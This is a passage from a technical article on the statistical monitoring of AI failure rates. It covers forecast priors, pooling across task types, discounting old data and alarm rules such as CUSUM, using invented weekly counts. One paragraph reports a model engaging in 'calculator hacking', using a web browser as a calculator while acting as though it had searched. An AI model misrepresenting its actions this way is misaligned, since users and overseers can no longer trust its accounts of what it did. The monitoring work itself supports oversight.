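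To use such a forecast as a prior, the operator needs a central value and an estimate of how wrong it might be. Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the operator is 90% sure that the true rate is within a factor of three of that, between 3.3 and 30. A gamma prior whose mean equals the forecast must have α/β = 0.0001. The operator then tries values of α until about 90% of the distribution lies in that range, which happens at α = 2.7 and β = 27,000.

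The gamma prior is unhelpfully lopsided. Of the 10% of probability outside the range, nearly all lies below 3.3 per 100,000, and less than 1% lies above 30. An operator who is as concerned about an underestimate as an overestimate should choose a smaller α than the 90% criterion suggests.

The prior also weighs more when the failure is rarer. With the same factor-of-three accuracy, a forecast of 1% weighs as much as 270 conversations, and a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 weighs as much as 159,000. For very rare failures, a prior that assumes only modest relative accuracy can therefore outweigh years of weekly batches.

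The prior's weight should come from a judgement about the forecast's accuracy rather than directly from the simulated counts, which account only for chance in the simulation. The larger risk is that the simulation differs from real use, and simulating more replies does not reduce that risk. If the forecast of 10 per 100,000 came from 20 failures in 200,000 simulated replies, using those counts directly would give a prior with a shape of about 20 and a rate of 200,000, more than seven times the weight of the prior above.

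### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the operator in the invented example had started with the 10-per-100,000 prior. After eight weeks and 80 failures, the posterior mean would be 82.7/35,000, or 0.24%, when the observed rate was 1.0%. Its standard deviation would be only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for the Jeffreys posterior, so the estimate would look more precise than the correct one despite being about four times too low. The operator could not tell from the posterior alone that the prior and the data disagree.

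One such error occurred when Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A factor-of-three prior around 1.7 has the same weight as 159,000 graded replies, so the operator would need to grade nine times as many, about 1.4 million, to move the posterior mean nine tenths of the way to the actual rate.

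A mixture prior limits the damage. The operator gives most of the probability, say 90%, to the forecast prior and the other 10% to a vague one such as Beta(½, ½). Each part updates as usual. The data also change how much each part counts. If *w* is the weight of the forecast prior, and *P<sub>f</sub>*(*k*) and *P<sub>v</sub>*(*k*) are the probabilities that the forecast prior and the vague prior gave to the observed count, then the new weight is

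$$w'=\frac{w\,P_f(k)}{w\,P_f(k)+(1-w)\,P_v(k)}.$$

Suppose the operator grades 10,000 replies and finds 4 cases of calculator hacking, about what the realised rate would produce. With the forecast prior alone, the estimated rate would be 4 per 100,000. But that count had a probability of only 0.012% under the forecast prior, compared with 0.15% under the vague prior, so the forecast's weight drops from 90% to 40% and the mixture estimates 28 per 100,000. With no failures in 10,000, the forecast would keep more than 99.9% of the weight, so including the vague prior changes the estimate very little when the forecast is good. In the invented data, the first week's 11 failures would shift practically all of the weight to the vague prior.

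The choice of vague prior matters more than usual here. Beta(½, ½) places 94% of its probability on failure rates above 1%, which lowers its weight when failures are rare. If the operator knows the rate is below 1% and restricts the vague prior to that range, the same 4 failures give it 96% of the weight instead of 60%.

### Sharing evidence between categories

Operators often want a failure rate for each task type as well as an overall one, but even a light prior can distort these rates a surprising amount. Suppose an operator divides a week's 1,000 conversations into 20 task types of 50 and applies Jeffreys smoothing to each. This adds half a failure to each type, or 10 in total. If the week had 10 actual failures, the smoothed rates average 20/1,020, or 1.96%, so smoothing each type separately nearly doubles the apparent failure rate from 1%.

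A separate, weak prior for each category works better when every category has plenty of data. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) run each prompt in a fixed set many times, mark every output as a pass or a failure, and give each prompt its own beta prior. For 100 harmful requests that GPT-4o mini should refuse, they chose Beta(½, ½), which favours values near 0 and 1, because they expected the model to refuse a given request either nearly always or hardly ever. They had no such expectation when comparing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 open-ended prompts, so they used Beta(1, 1).

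The separate posteriors showed differences that an average would have hidden. Overall, a judge model preferred each system's answers about half the time, but it reliably preferred GPT-4o mini's on 23 prompts, choosing them more than 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 nano's on about 20 others, with ties counted in GPT-4.1 nano's favour. There was also a 90% probability that the model being tested refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time.

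Longjohn and colleagues' results give weaker support to their other claim, that a single run overstates reliability. An agent built on GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 of 27 research questions correctly in one run, but only about 6 questions had a pass rate above 90%. These figures measure different things, because the agent will usually also answer a question with a 60% pass rate correctly in a single run. Its average pass rate was about 54%, which would give 14 or 15 correct answers in a typical run, not far from 17.

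The number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold is also sensitive to the prior. If a prompt passes 15 times out of 15, the probability that its true pass rate exceeds 90% is 81% under Beta(1, 1) and 93% under Beta(½, ½). More attempts at the uncertain prompts reduce this sensitivity. When Longjohn and colleagues used each new attempt on the prompt that would most reduce the uncertainty, they needed 40–67% fewer attempts on the research questions than when they took the prompts in turn. The method saved no attempts on the harmful requests when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because most of the prompts needed equal checking.

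Weekly samples rarely offer 15 attempts at anything, so small categories have to borrow from one another. Partial pooling does this with a hierarchical model, in which the categories share a prior and the data from all of them help to determine it. If category *j* has failure rate *p<sub>j</sub>*, the model assumes

$$p_j\sim\text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu\big),$$

where μ is the average rate across categories and ν measures how closely they cluster around it. For given values of μ and ν, the posterior mean for a category with *k<sub>j</sub>* failures in *n<sub>j</sub>* conversations is

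$$\frac{k_j+\nu\mu}{n_j+\nu}.$$

A category with far more than ν conversations keeps its own rate, and one with far fewer moves close to the average.

Partial pooling can make the estimates for sparse categories much more accurate. Suppose the true rates of the 20 task types have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, which corresponds to ν = 500. The raw rate from 50 conversations has a typical error of 1.4 points, and partial pooling reduces it to about 0.4. Pooling also corrects the overall figure, since with μ at 1% the 20 smoothed rates average 1.0% again.

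*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind called HIP-LLM. It pools related task types, such as two sorts of Python programming, but treats broad domains such as coding and reading comprehension as independent. It then combines the categories, weighting each by its share of real use. Based on the paper's test results, GPT-4o's success rate in reading comprehension would fall from 87% to 59% if the harder of two benchmarks went from 10% of use to 90%.

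HIP-LLM also works with a set of priors instead of one, and reports the range of answers they produce. This suits an expert who can give only rough figures. In one example, an assessor believes that a model succeeds 80–90% of the time, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give μ (here a success rate) a beta prior, with *a* between 8 and 18 and *b* between 2 and 4, and give ν a gamma prior with a mean between 30 and 100. However, the ranges for *a* and *b* are looser than the stated belief, because *a* = 8 with *b* = 4 gives an expected success rate of 67%, well below the assessor's 80–90%. Anyone who sets ranges for several parameters should check the extreme combinations.

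The evidence that pooling improves accuracy is weak here. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6% and four task types, with 100 to 1,000 observations each. When the usage shares were correct, separate models with Beta(1, 1) priors missed the true rate by 0.8 percentage points, and HiBayES, an earlier model with partial pooling, missed it by 1.1. HIP-LLM's errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior. Separate models with informative priors also did better than HiBayES, but those priors were centred on the true rates. All of these errors are small compared with the 90% intervals, which were around 5 to 6 points wide, so they give little reason to prefer any of the methods. The simulation was also not a hard test of sparse data, since every task type had at least 100 observations. The results for larger samples are harder to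 use because, in two of the three cases, HIP-LLM's medians lie below the lower end of its own 90% interval, which cannot be right.

The main danger of pooling is that it can hide a rise confined to one category. Suppose one of the 20 task types goes from a 1% failure rate to 5%. The expected weekly total rises only from 10 failures to 12, which is well within chance variation. After four weeks, that category has about 10 failures in 200 conversations. With ν = 500, its pooled estimate is 15/700, or 2.1%, so a fivefold rise looks like a doubling. A long period of similar failure rates across categories can make this worse, because the model may then estimate a much larger ν. At ν = 5,000, the pooled estimate would be 1.2%. A model that keeps re-estimating ν will lower it and pool less as the changed category accumulates failures, but the 19 stable categories slow this adjustment.

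The rise is much easier to see in the raw count. Using μ = 1% and ν = 500 from before the rise, the operator would expect 2 failures in those 200 conversations, and the probability of 10 or more would be about one in a thousand. So the operator can report the pooled rates but should check each category's raw count against its forecast. With 20 categories, at least one would look that unusual by chance about 2% of the time.

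## Updating the forecast and forgetting old data

Each week the operator forecasts the next failure count, observes the count, scores the forecast, and updates the model. The forecast has to come before the count, because otherwise the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts.

### The weekly cycle

If the failure rate has a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution before a batch of *n* conversations, averaging the binomial probability of *k* failures over that distribution gives the forecast:

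$$P(k)=\int_0^1\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,dp=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)}.$$

Here *B*(*a*, *b*) is the beta function, the constant that makes the beta density integrate to one. The powers of *p* and 1 − *p* combine as they did in the update, and statisticians call the result the beta-binomial distribution. Writing *m* for the prior mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), it has mean *nm* and variance

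$$n\,m(1-m)\,\frac{a+b+n}{a+b+1}.$$

The first part is the binomial variance for a known rate, and the fraction adds the uncertainty about the rate.

The posterior after the first eight weeks of the invented data is Beta(80.5, 7920.5), which gives a forecast for week 9 with a mean of 10.1 failures and a standard deviation of 3.3. The actual count was 17. Under this forecast, the probability of exactly 17 failures was 1.5%, and the probability of 17 or more was 3.6%, a little higher than the 2.6% it would be if the failure rate were known to be 1%.

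The natural logarithm of that probability, which Williams and colleagues used to score their pre-release forecasts, is −4.2 for week 9, whereas a correct forecast of this width would average about −2.6. The operator then adds week 9's 17 failures and 983 successes to get Beta(97.5, 8903.5), which raises the estimated rate to 1.08% and the forecast for week 10 to 10.8 failures.

The gamma prior for a Poisson count works the same way. With shape α and rate β, the forecast for *E* units of use is a negative binomial distribution with mean *E*α/β and variance (*E*α/β)(1 + *E*/β).

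### Why a constant rate reacts slowly

Each new batch moves the estimate a fraction *n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*) of the way to the batch's observed rate. For the invented data, that fraction is almost 1 in week 1, 11% in week 9 and 8% in week 12. After a year it would be 2%. The longer a system has been stable, the more slowly the estimate follows a change. If the true rate steps up after eight weeks, the estimate takes another eight weeks to get halfway to the new level, and if the rate steps up after a year, it takes another year.

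The forecast also becomes too narrow. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, measured this using 31,881 failures among 504,624 disk drives at the storage company Backblaze. For 169 well-observed combinations of drive model and year, they made forecast ranges that should have contained 95% of the annual failure counts. The ranges contained 44% when the statistical model left out variation from year to year, and 92% when it allowed for good and bad years, both for the whole fleet and for single drive models.

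### Forgetting with a discount factor

The simplest remedy is to shrink the old evidence before adding the new. The operator picks a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 and, with each batch, replaces *a* and *b* by

$$a_t=\delta a_{t-1}+k_t,\qquad b_t=\delta b_{t-1}+(n-k_t).$$

Multiplying both numbers by δ leaves the distribution's mean unchanged and raises its variance by a factor of about 1/δ. The operator then forecasts from this wider distribution. With δ = 0.8, the week 9 forecast still has a mean of 10.1, but its standard deviation rises from 3.3 to 3.6.

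The sum *a* + *b* is the effective sample size, and it no longer grows without limit. The latest batch counts as *n* conversations, the one before as δ*n*, the one before that as δ²*n*, and so on, so the total approaches

$$n(1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots)=\frac{n}{1-\delta}.$$

With 1,000 conversations a week and δ = 0.8, that is 5,000. Once the total has settled, dividing the update for *a* by it gives

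$$m_t=\delta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\delta)\,\frac{k_t}{n},$$

where *m<sub>t</sub>* is the estimated rate after week *t*. This is an exponentially weighted average, a standard forecasting tool, in which each new observed rate gets a fixed weight of 1 − δ. If batches differ in size, the estimate is the weighted average of the counts divided by the weighted average of the batch sizes, so a small batch moves it less.

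In the invented data, the estimate with a forgetting factor of δ = 0.8 rises from 1.01% in week 8 to 1.17%, 1.38%, 1.49% and 1.64% in weeks 9 to 12. Without forgetting, it reaches only 1.33% by week 12. The observed rate over the last four weeks was 1.98%, so the estimate with forgetting still lags, but forgetting raises the weight on those weeks from 33% to 63%.

The rule comes from Bayesian forecasting work in the 1970s. In 1979 the statistician Jim Smith extended a "steady" model for normally distributed data to other kinds of data, including beta-binomial and Poisson–gamma counts. His version raises the posterior density to the power δ and rescales it, which keeps the distribution's peak fixed rather than its mean. Fernandes (1990), in *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models*, uses the version given above, which he and his supervisor Andrew Harvey published in 1989. They kept the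 mean fixed because they wanted forecasts for all future periods to equal the current estimate.

The choice between these rules matters when failures are rare. Smith's rule turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(δ(*a* − 1) + 1, δ(*b* − 1) + 1), so a distribution that starts from Beta(1, 1) keeps that prior however much data it forgets. Under the mean-preserving rule, the prior fades along with the data. Suppose *a* is 2 and the next ten batches contain no failures. With δ = 0.8, *a* falls to 0.2, and the estimated rate drops to about 4 per 100,000, based on only 5,000 effective conversations. A single failure would then be very surprising. The operator can prevent this by discounting towards the original prior, which means replacing *a* with δ*a* + (1 − δ)*a*<sub>0</sub>, and *b* likewise, where *a*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub> are the prior's values. Smith's rule is the case where both are 1.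 For counts like those in the invented data, all these rules give nearly the same answer.

### A rate that takes random steps

Discounting widens the distribution without saying how the rate moves. The local-level model does. It assumes that the rate takes a random step each week, with mean zero and variance *q*, and that each observed rate equals the true rate plus sampling noise:

$$p_t=p_{t-1}+\eta_t,\quad \operatorname{Var}(\eta_t)=q;\qquad \frac{k_t}{n}=p_t+\varepsilon_t,\quad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t)=R=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

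If the variance of the estimate after one batch is *P*, it grows to *P* + *q* by the next. The estimate then moves a fraction (*P* + *q*)/(*P* + *q* + *R*) of the way towards the new batch's observed rate, and its variance falls to 1/(1/(*P* + *q*) + 1/*R*). These are the equations of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings.

After enough batches the fraction settles at a constant, so the local-level model also produces an exponentially weighted average. Setting the constant equal to 1 − δ gives the correspondence in Fernandes's thesis:

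$$q=\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{\delta}\,R.$$

At a 1% rate with 1,000 conversations a week, δ = 0.8 corresponds to a typical change of 0.07 percentage points in a week, or about half a point over a year. An operator may find the weekly step size easier to judge than δ. It also shows why discounting handles sudden jumps poorly. A jump from 1% to 2% in one week is about 14 typical steps, which is practically impossible under the model, so the estimate spreads the jump over many weeks.

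The match between δ and *q* holds only while batches arrive every week at the same size. If the operator doubles the batch to 2,000 conversations and the rate moves as before, the matching δ falls from 0.80 to 0.73, because a larger batch makes older data less useful. Missed weeks matter more, since over ten weeks without a batch, discounting at 0.8 a week multiplies the variance by 9.3, while adding *q* each week multiplies it by 3.5. Zhang and Esposito use the additive version to calculate how long an evaluation stays informative, and get roughly five weeks for Zara.

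Random steps of fixed size can also take a small rate below zero. Applying the steps to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), keeps the rate above zero, but the exact formulas no longer apply. Mike West, Jeff Harrison and Helio Migon proposed an approximation in 1985 as part of their dynamic generalised linear models. They track only the mean and variance of the log-odds, find the beta distribution that matches them, update it with the new count, and convert the result back to a mean and variance. One of their examples, weekly counts of people who responded to advertising for a chocolate bar, has the same form as a failure monitor. Fernandes objected that they never specify the full distribution of the log-odds, and that they force forecasts several steps ahead into a convenient shape. The second objection matters little for a monitor that forecasts one week at a time. The method is worth using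 when the operator wants to add effects such as a release or a seasonal pattern. Otherwise, the discounted beta is simpler.

### Live estimates and hindsight

Everything so far is filtering, meaning that the estimate for week 8 uses only weeks 1 to 8. Once later batches arrive, the operator can go back and improve it, which statisticians call retrospective smoothing. With a discount factor, the calculation runs backwards from the latest week:

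$$\tilde m_t=(1-\delta)\,m_t+\delta\,\tilde m_{t+1},$$

where *m̃<sub>t</sub>* is the retrospective estimate and the one for the last week equals the filtered one. Hindsight is more precise, because it draws on both sides. In the middle of a long series with δ = 0.8, it raises the effective sample size from 5,000 conversations to 9,000.

The retrospective estimate also can't be used for a live alarm, because it depends on later data, and it can invalidate a test of one. In the invented data, the filtered estimate for week 8 is 1.01%. The retrospective estimate is 1.39%, although week 8 had only 10 failures, because it includes the high counts from the weeks that followed. Even for week 6, which had the lowest count, the retrospective estimate is 1.24%. An operator who tested an alarm on these figures would wrongly conclude that it could have sounded before the rise began. A valid test uses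 the filtered estimate for each week and a discount factor chosen without the later data.

Retrospective estimates are useful for reviewing a gradual change but less useful for dating a sudden one, because they turn the step in week 9 into a ramp that starts several weeks earlier.

### Choosing how quickly to forget

The operator can compare discount factors by summing the weekly log scores for each one. Each forecast uses only data from earlier weeks, so a small δ does not improve the score just by making the model fit past counts closely. Fernandes chooses the δ that maximises this sum, which is the same as maximum likelihood.

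The table applies the method to the invented data. The scores are differences from a model without forgetting, so positive numbers favour forgetting.

| δ | Limiting effective sample size | Week 12 estimate | Score, weeks 2–8 | Score, weeks 9–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1.33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 1.64% | −0.4 | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 1.92% | −1.0 | +5.7 | +4.7 |
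| 0.4 | 1,667 | 2.07% | −2.1 | +6.3 | +4.2 |

The best total is at δ = 0.6, which gave the observed counts about 100 times the probability that the constant-rate model did. But the whole advantage comes from the four weeks after a single step up in the failure rate. On weeks 2 to 8 alone, not forgetting at all scores best. An operator who had tuned δ on those stable weeks would have picked the setting that was slowest to respond to the rise. Tuning it afterwards would give a value suited to the rise that had already happened.

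In simulations of the Poisson–gamma model, Fernandes found that maximum likelihood estimated δ well in large samples, but in small and moderate samples a significant share of the estimates were exactly 1 even though the true value was lower. So a best-scoring δ of 1 after a few months of batches is weak evidence that the failure rate is constant.

Extra scatter can also lower the best-scoring δ and so look like drift. Fernandes modelled the number of goals England scored in football matches against Scotland at Hampden Park. With Poisson counts, the best δ was 0.844. When he switched to a negative binomial model, which allows more scatter around the same average, it rose to 0.965, and the log-likelihood improved by less than 0.5. The two models imply different amounts of drift in England's scoring rate but fit the data almost equally well. Drift differs from scatter only in that its effects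 persist into later batches, which is hard to see in a short or noisy series.

For a new monitor, I would not trust the score to pick δ, but that judgement needs a substitute.

The operator can estimate how far the failure rate might plausibly move in an ordinary week, convert that step into δ, and change δ only if another value scores clearly better over many batches. Fernandes considered values above 0.8 to be those of practical interest. Forgetting old data quickly can also hide a slow rise, because the forecast rises with the failure rate and no single count looks surprising.

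### Widening the forecast at a known release

A discount factor that suits ordinary weeks reduces the weight of old data too slowly when the operator has just replaced the AI model. West and Harrison (1989), in *Subjective intervention in formal models*, argue that users must be able to intervene in a forecasting model, since they often know about events that it cannot represent. The release of a new AI model is such an event, and the operator knows its date.

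The simplest intervention is to discount much more heavily once. Suppose a release had gone out just before week 9, and the operator had multiplied *a* and *b* by 0.1 that week and by 0.8 in the other weeks. The estimate would have been 1.50% after one batch and 1.94% by week 12, compared with 1.17% and 1.64% under ordinary discounting. If the release had changed nothing, the heavier discount would have made the estimate noisier for a few weeks. A gentler alternative is the mixture prior described for pre-release forecasts, which combines the old distribution with a wide one.

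Widening the forecast at a release allows for the failure rate to move in either direction. This is usually right, because a release intended as an improvement can still make things worse. Zhang and Esposito's model separates the effect of a release from the weekly random steps and treats its sign as uncertain. The separation also matters for estimating *q*, because if release weeks are included, a few large jumps inflate *q* and the monitor then discounts old data too quickly in ordinary weeks.

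However, a reset makes a bad release harder to notice. With the heavier discount, the forecast for week 9 has a standard deviation of 5.8 failures instead of 3.6, so a count of 17 is only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The operator should therefore compare the first batches after a release with the old forecast to check whether the failure rate has changed, and use the reset model to estimate the new rate.

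With enough data from before and after the date, the model can estimate the size of the step. Fernandes did this for the British seat belt law of January 1983, using monthly deaths among drivers of light goods vehicles from 1969 to 1984. He gave the law its own term, included seasonal effects, and used a discount factor of 0.934 to allow for gradual changes. The estimate for the law's term was a 24% fall in deaths. An AI operator could give a release its own term in the same way, but that term would also include the effects of anything else that changed on that date.

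### Whether to project a trend

Neither discounting nor the local-level model includes a trend, so the average forecast for every future week equals the current estimate, and only the uncertainty grows. To get the full distribution several weeks ahead, Fernandes recommends simulating many runs. Each run draws a count from the next week's forecast, updates the model as if that count had occurred, and repeats these steps for each later week.

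Assuming that rising counts will keep rising can give a good forecast for next week and a bad one for later weeks. A straight line through the twelve invented counts climbs by 1.15 failures a week. Extending it gives 21 failures for week 13, which is about right if the rate has stepped up to 2%. For week 26 it gives 36, whereas a rate of 2% would give 20.

Amer and Long compared such assumptions on the Backblaze drives. Their statistical model gives each drive a failure rate based on its age and drive model, multiplied by a calendar-year effect shared by the whole fleet. They fitted it to data up to the end of each year from 2017 to 2025 and forecast the following year's failures, given how long the drives were actually in use. For 2026, they had data for only the first half of the year. They also forecast two and three years ahead where the records allowed.

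The table compares four models that differ only in their assumption about the year effect. The score is the log probability of the next year's counts, summed over the nine test years. Scores are relative to the random walk model, in which the year effect changes by random steps. The last two columns show total predicted failures divided by total observed failures.

| Year effect | Score | Predicted/observed, 1 year ahead | Predicted/observed, 3 years ahead |
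|---|---|---|---|
| None | −26 | 1.38 | 1.81 |
| Independent each year | −12 | 2.64 | 4.04 |
| Random walk | 0 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
| Random walk with a trend | 0 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

Including the trend did not change the score, but it removed nearly all of the overprediction in total failures. A fifth assumption, that the year effect tends to return to its long-run average, was used only in a slightly simpler version of the model, which predicted 1.59 times the observed failures. Treating years as independent gave the worst forecast of the totals because it predicts a return to the average of past years, which was too high after the fleet's failure rate had fallen so far. By 2026 the estimated year effect was 18% of its 2013 level, with most of the fall between 2015 and 2020.

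These results support trends less strongly than the last row suggests. The total of 1.01 is close to 1 because errors in different years cancelled out. Forecasts for single years ranged from 0.70 to 2.03 times the observed count, and every version predicted about twice the actual number of failures in 2020, or more. A model with no year effect and no allowance for good and bad years also got the one-year total right, at 1.00, though its score was about 2,050 lower. Three years ahead, both that model and the one with a trend were typically off by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7. Amer and Long also used the test years while developing their models, so none of these comparisons is a test on unseen data.

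The data also could not show how long the trend would last. The estimated fall was about 13% a year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 24% to no change. When Amer and Long let the trend fade, the score barely changed, but the predicted one-year total rose to 1.19 times the observed failures. The choice matters much more over longer periods. Different assumptions about future years changed the estimated chance of a drive surviving fifteen years by up to 27 percentage points.

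Random steps without a trend are the better default for a weekly failure monitor. The monitor forecasts only one batch ahead, where a trend adds little, and it seldom has enough history to estimate a trend. An operator who needs a forecast for several months ahead, say to plan how many human reviewers to hire, should calculate it with and without a trend and plan for the range between the two results.

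## Rules for deciding that the rate has changed

The operator has a forecast for each count and now needs a rule for deciding when the counts differ enough from the forecasts to raise an alarm. The rule can be based on how improbable the latest count was, whether the rate is above a set limit, the combined evidence from several weeks, or an estimate of when the rate last changed. The calculations below use weeks 1 to 8 of the invented data as the baseline period and test only for rises in the rate. The alarm thresholds are examples, since a sensible choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

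### The predictive tail check

The simplest rule uses the forecast probability of a count at least as high as the one observed:

$$u_t=\sum_{j=k_t}^{n}P(j),$$

where *P*(*j*) is the forecast probability of *j* failures in week *t*. The operator raises an alarm if *u<sub>t</sub>* is below a threshold such as 1%.

The result depends heavily on which forecast the operator uses. The operator can freeze the posterior from the baseline period, Beta(80.5, 7920.5), and forecast from it every week, or keep updating it with a discount factor, here 0.8.

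| Week | Failures | Tail probability, frozen baseline | Tail probability, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 21 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 11 | 19 | 1.1% | 13% |
| 12 | 22 | 0.15% | 7% |

With a 1% threshold, the frozen baseline raises alarms in weeks 10 and 12. The forecast with forgetting raises none, although the observed rate has doubled. Each high count raises the forecast's mean, which goes from 10 failures in week 9 to 15 in week 12, so the next high count looks more normal.

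The tail check doesn't require the operator to guess how large a change will be, and it works well for large, sudden changes. If the true rate is 2%, about half of all weeks reach the 20 failures needed for an alarm under the frozen baseline. The check is poor at detecting small, lasting changes because it uses only one week's data at a time. At a true rate of 1.3%, only about 4% of weeks reach 20 failures, so the operator would wait nearly half a year on average for an alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, notes that methods that also use past observations gain most when the change is small.

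### Beta Distribution Drift Detection

A tail check has to use the predictive distribution of the failure count, because the posterior for the failure rate leaves out the chance variation in the new batch. *Beta Distribution Drift Detection for Adaptive Classifiers* (Fleckenstein, Kauschke and Fürnkranz, 2018) uses the posterior instead.

The BD3 detector monitors the errors of a classifier in batches. It keeps a beta distribution for the error rate and finds the bounds that contain 95% and 99.7% of the distribution. If the observed error rate in the next batch is above the upper 95% bound, BD3 gives a warning. If it is above the upper 99.7% bound, BD3 declares drift and resets the distribution to its starting values.

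In the invented data, the failure rates for weeks 6 and 7, which had 7 and 13 failures, fall outside the plain posterior's 95% interval of 0.80% to 1.24%. The predictive distribution's 95% range of 4 to 17 failures includes the count from every baseline week.

BD3 modifies the plain posterior by dividing both parameters of the beta distribution by a decay factor before adding each batch. The decay factor starts just below 4 and falls towards 1.1 as batches accumulate, which is equivalent to multiplying by a discount factor that rises from about 0.25 to 0.91. In the long run, the posterior carries as much weight as 11 batches of data.

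This rescaling hides the problem at first, because during the first eight batches the posterior rests on less than two batches' worth of data and is wide enough to cover much of the sampling noise. With a starting rate of 1%, BD3 declares no drift in the baseline weeks, although the 13 failures in week 7 fall almost exactly on the warning bound. It then gives warnings in weeks 9 and 10 but never declares drift. By week 11 its estimated rate has already reached 1.7%, and neither of the last two counts produces a warning.

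After a long stable period, BD3 has the opposite fault: it raises too many false alarms. With a 1% failure rate and weekly batches of 1,000 conversations, the drift bound settles at about 1.31%. A batch with 14 or more failures exceeds it, which happens in 13% of weeks even when the rate is stable. For the upper end of a 99.7% interval, that figure should be 0.15%. Resets bring the long-run false-alarm rate below 13% because each one widens the bounds again, but the rescaling never accounts for the size of the new batch.

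The published experiments mostly tested the early phase. Fleckenstein and colleagues simulated streams of errors in which the error rate jumped by 10 to 70 percentage points, with as few as three batches of 200 between jumps. BD3 missed about 3% of the smallest jumps and none of the larger ones, while DDM, an older detector, missed more than half of the smallest. But BD3 had false-positive rates of 4% to 9%, compared with 1% to 3% for DDM, as one would expect if its bounds were too narrow.

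The experiments also measured the accuracy of a classifier that adapted after each alarm. On a simulated task that changed gradually, accuracy was 93.2% with BD3 and 92.2% with DDM. On real electricity prices, it was 73.1% with BD3, 72.3% with DDM and 72.7% with no detector. These differences are small, and they depend on the classifier as well as the detector. None of the experiments involved a rare failure whose rate rises by one percentage point. An operator who likes the simplicity of BD3 can keep its update but take the bounds from the beta-binomial forecast.

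### The probability that the rate is above a limit

The posterior is the right distribution for a question about the rate itself. If the operator has decided that a failure rate above *L* is unacceptable, the statistic is

$$P(p_t>L\mid k_1,\dots,k_t)=\int_L^1 f_t(p)\,dp,$$

where *f<sub>t</sub>* is the posterior density after week *t*. The operator raises an alarm if this probability exceeds a threshold.

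Suppose the limit is 1.5% and the discount factor is 0.8. The probability that the failure rate exceeds the limit is 0.3% after week 8, then 3%, 24%, 47% and 78% after weeks 9 to 12. An alarm set at 50% would go off in week 12. If the posterior weighted all twelve weeks equally instead of discounting older ones, the probability would be under 6% even in week 12, too low to trigger the alarm.

This rule can miss real drift. With a limit of 1.5%, it should give no alarm if the rate rises from 0.5% to 1.4%, even though the rate has nearly tripled. That is acceptable if action is worthwhile only above the limit. An operator who wants to know about any change needs another rule as well.

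Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, tested the rule on simulated batches of 500 items, with a 2% limit on the defect rate. The rate stayed at 1% for 50 batches, rose to 4% over the next 60, and later fell. Ross modeled the log-odds of a defect as a random walk and approximated the posterior with thousands of simulated rates, a method called particle filtering.

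Requiring a higher probability before raising an alarm reduced early alarms but lengthened the delay after the rate crossed the limit. With an alarm at a 50% probability of being over the limit, the delay averaged 2.9 batches and there were 0.26 early alarms per run. At 90%, the delay was 9.0 batches and there were almost no early alarms. Ross also chose a threshold to give about one false alarm in 200 stable batches, which worked out at a probability of only 1.5%. Each run then had 1.6 early alarms on average, so the alarm was often on before the rate crossed the limit, and the average delay was practically zero. These early alarms had a basis, since the rate was already climbing. After the rate returned to an acceptable level, the alarm took about 12 batches to clear.

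A threshold can also be based on costs. Katz would act when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of acting needlessly divided by the cost of leaving a real shift alone. This is a reasonable starting point, but it treats each week as a separate decision and ignores the data that another week of waiting would bring. *Remarks on Bayesian Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) points out that alarm rules based on a posterior probability are not optimal in general, despite frequent claims that they are, and cites a counterexample from 1965.

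### CUSUM

Three weeks of mildly high counts can be better evidence of a change than one very high count. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up such evidence. The operator names a normal rate *p*<sub>0</sub> and a raised rate *p*<sub>1</sub>, and scores each batch by how much more probable its count is under the raised rate:

$$z_t=k_t\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(n-k_t)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0},\qquad S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t).$$

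The operator raises an alarm when *S<sub>t</sub>* passes a set level. This total never goes below zero, so a long stable period cannot push it far down and delay a later alarm.

With *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1% and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 2%, a batch raises the total if it has 15 or more failures and lowers it otherwise. No baseline week had more than 13 failures, so the total is still zero after week 8. It then rises to 1.8, 6.4, 9.6 and 15.0 in weeks 9 to 12. A total of 6.4 means the counts in weeks 9 and 10 were about 600 times as probable at a 2% rate as at 1%. With an alarm level of 5, the alarm goes off in week 10.

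*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) traces this approach to the statistician E. S. Page, who in 1954 and 1955 proposed testing repeatedly against an assumed new value. An alternative is to add up the counts in a moving window, such as the last four weeks, but the operator then has to choose the window's length. With CUSUM, the data in effect determine the length, because the count starts from the last time the total was zero.

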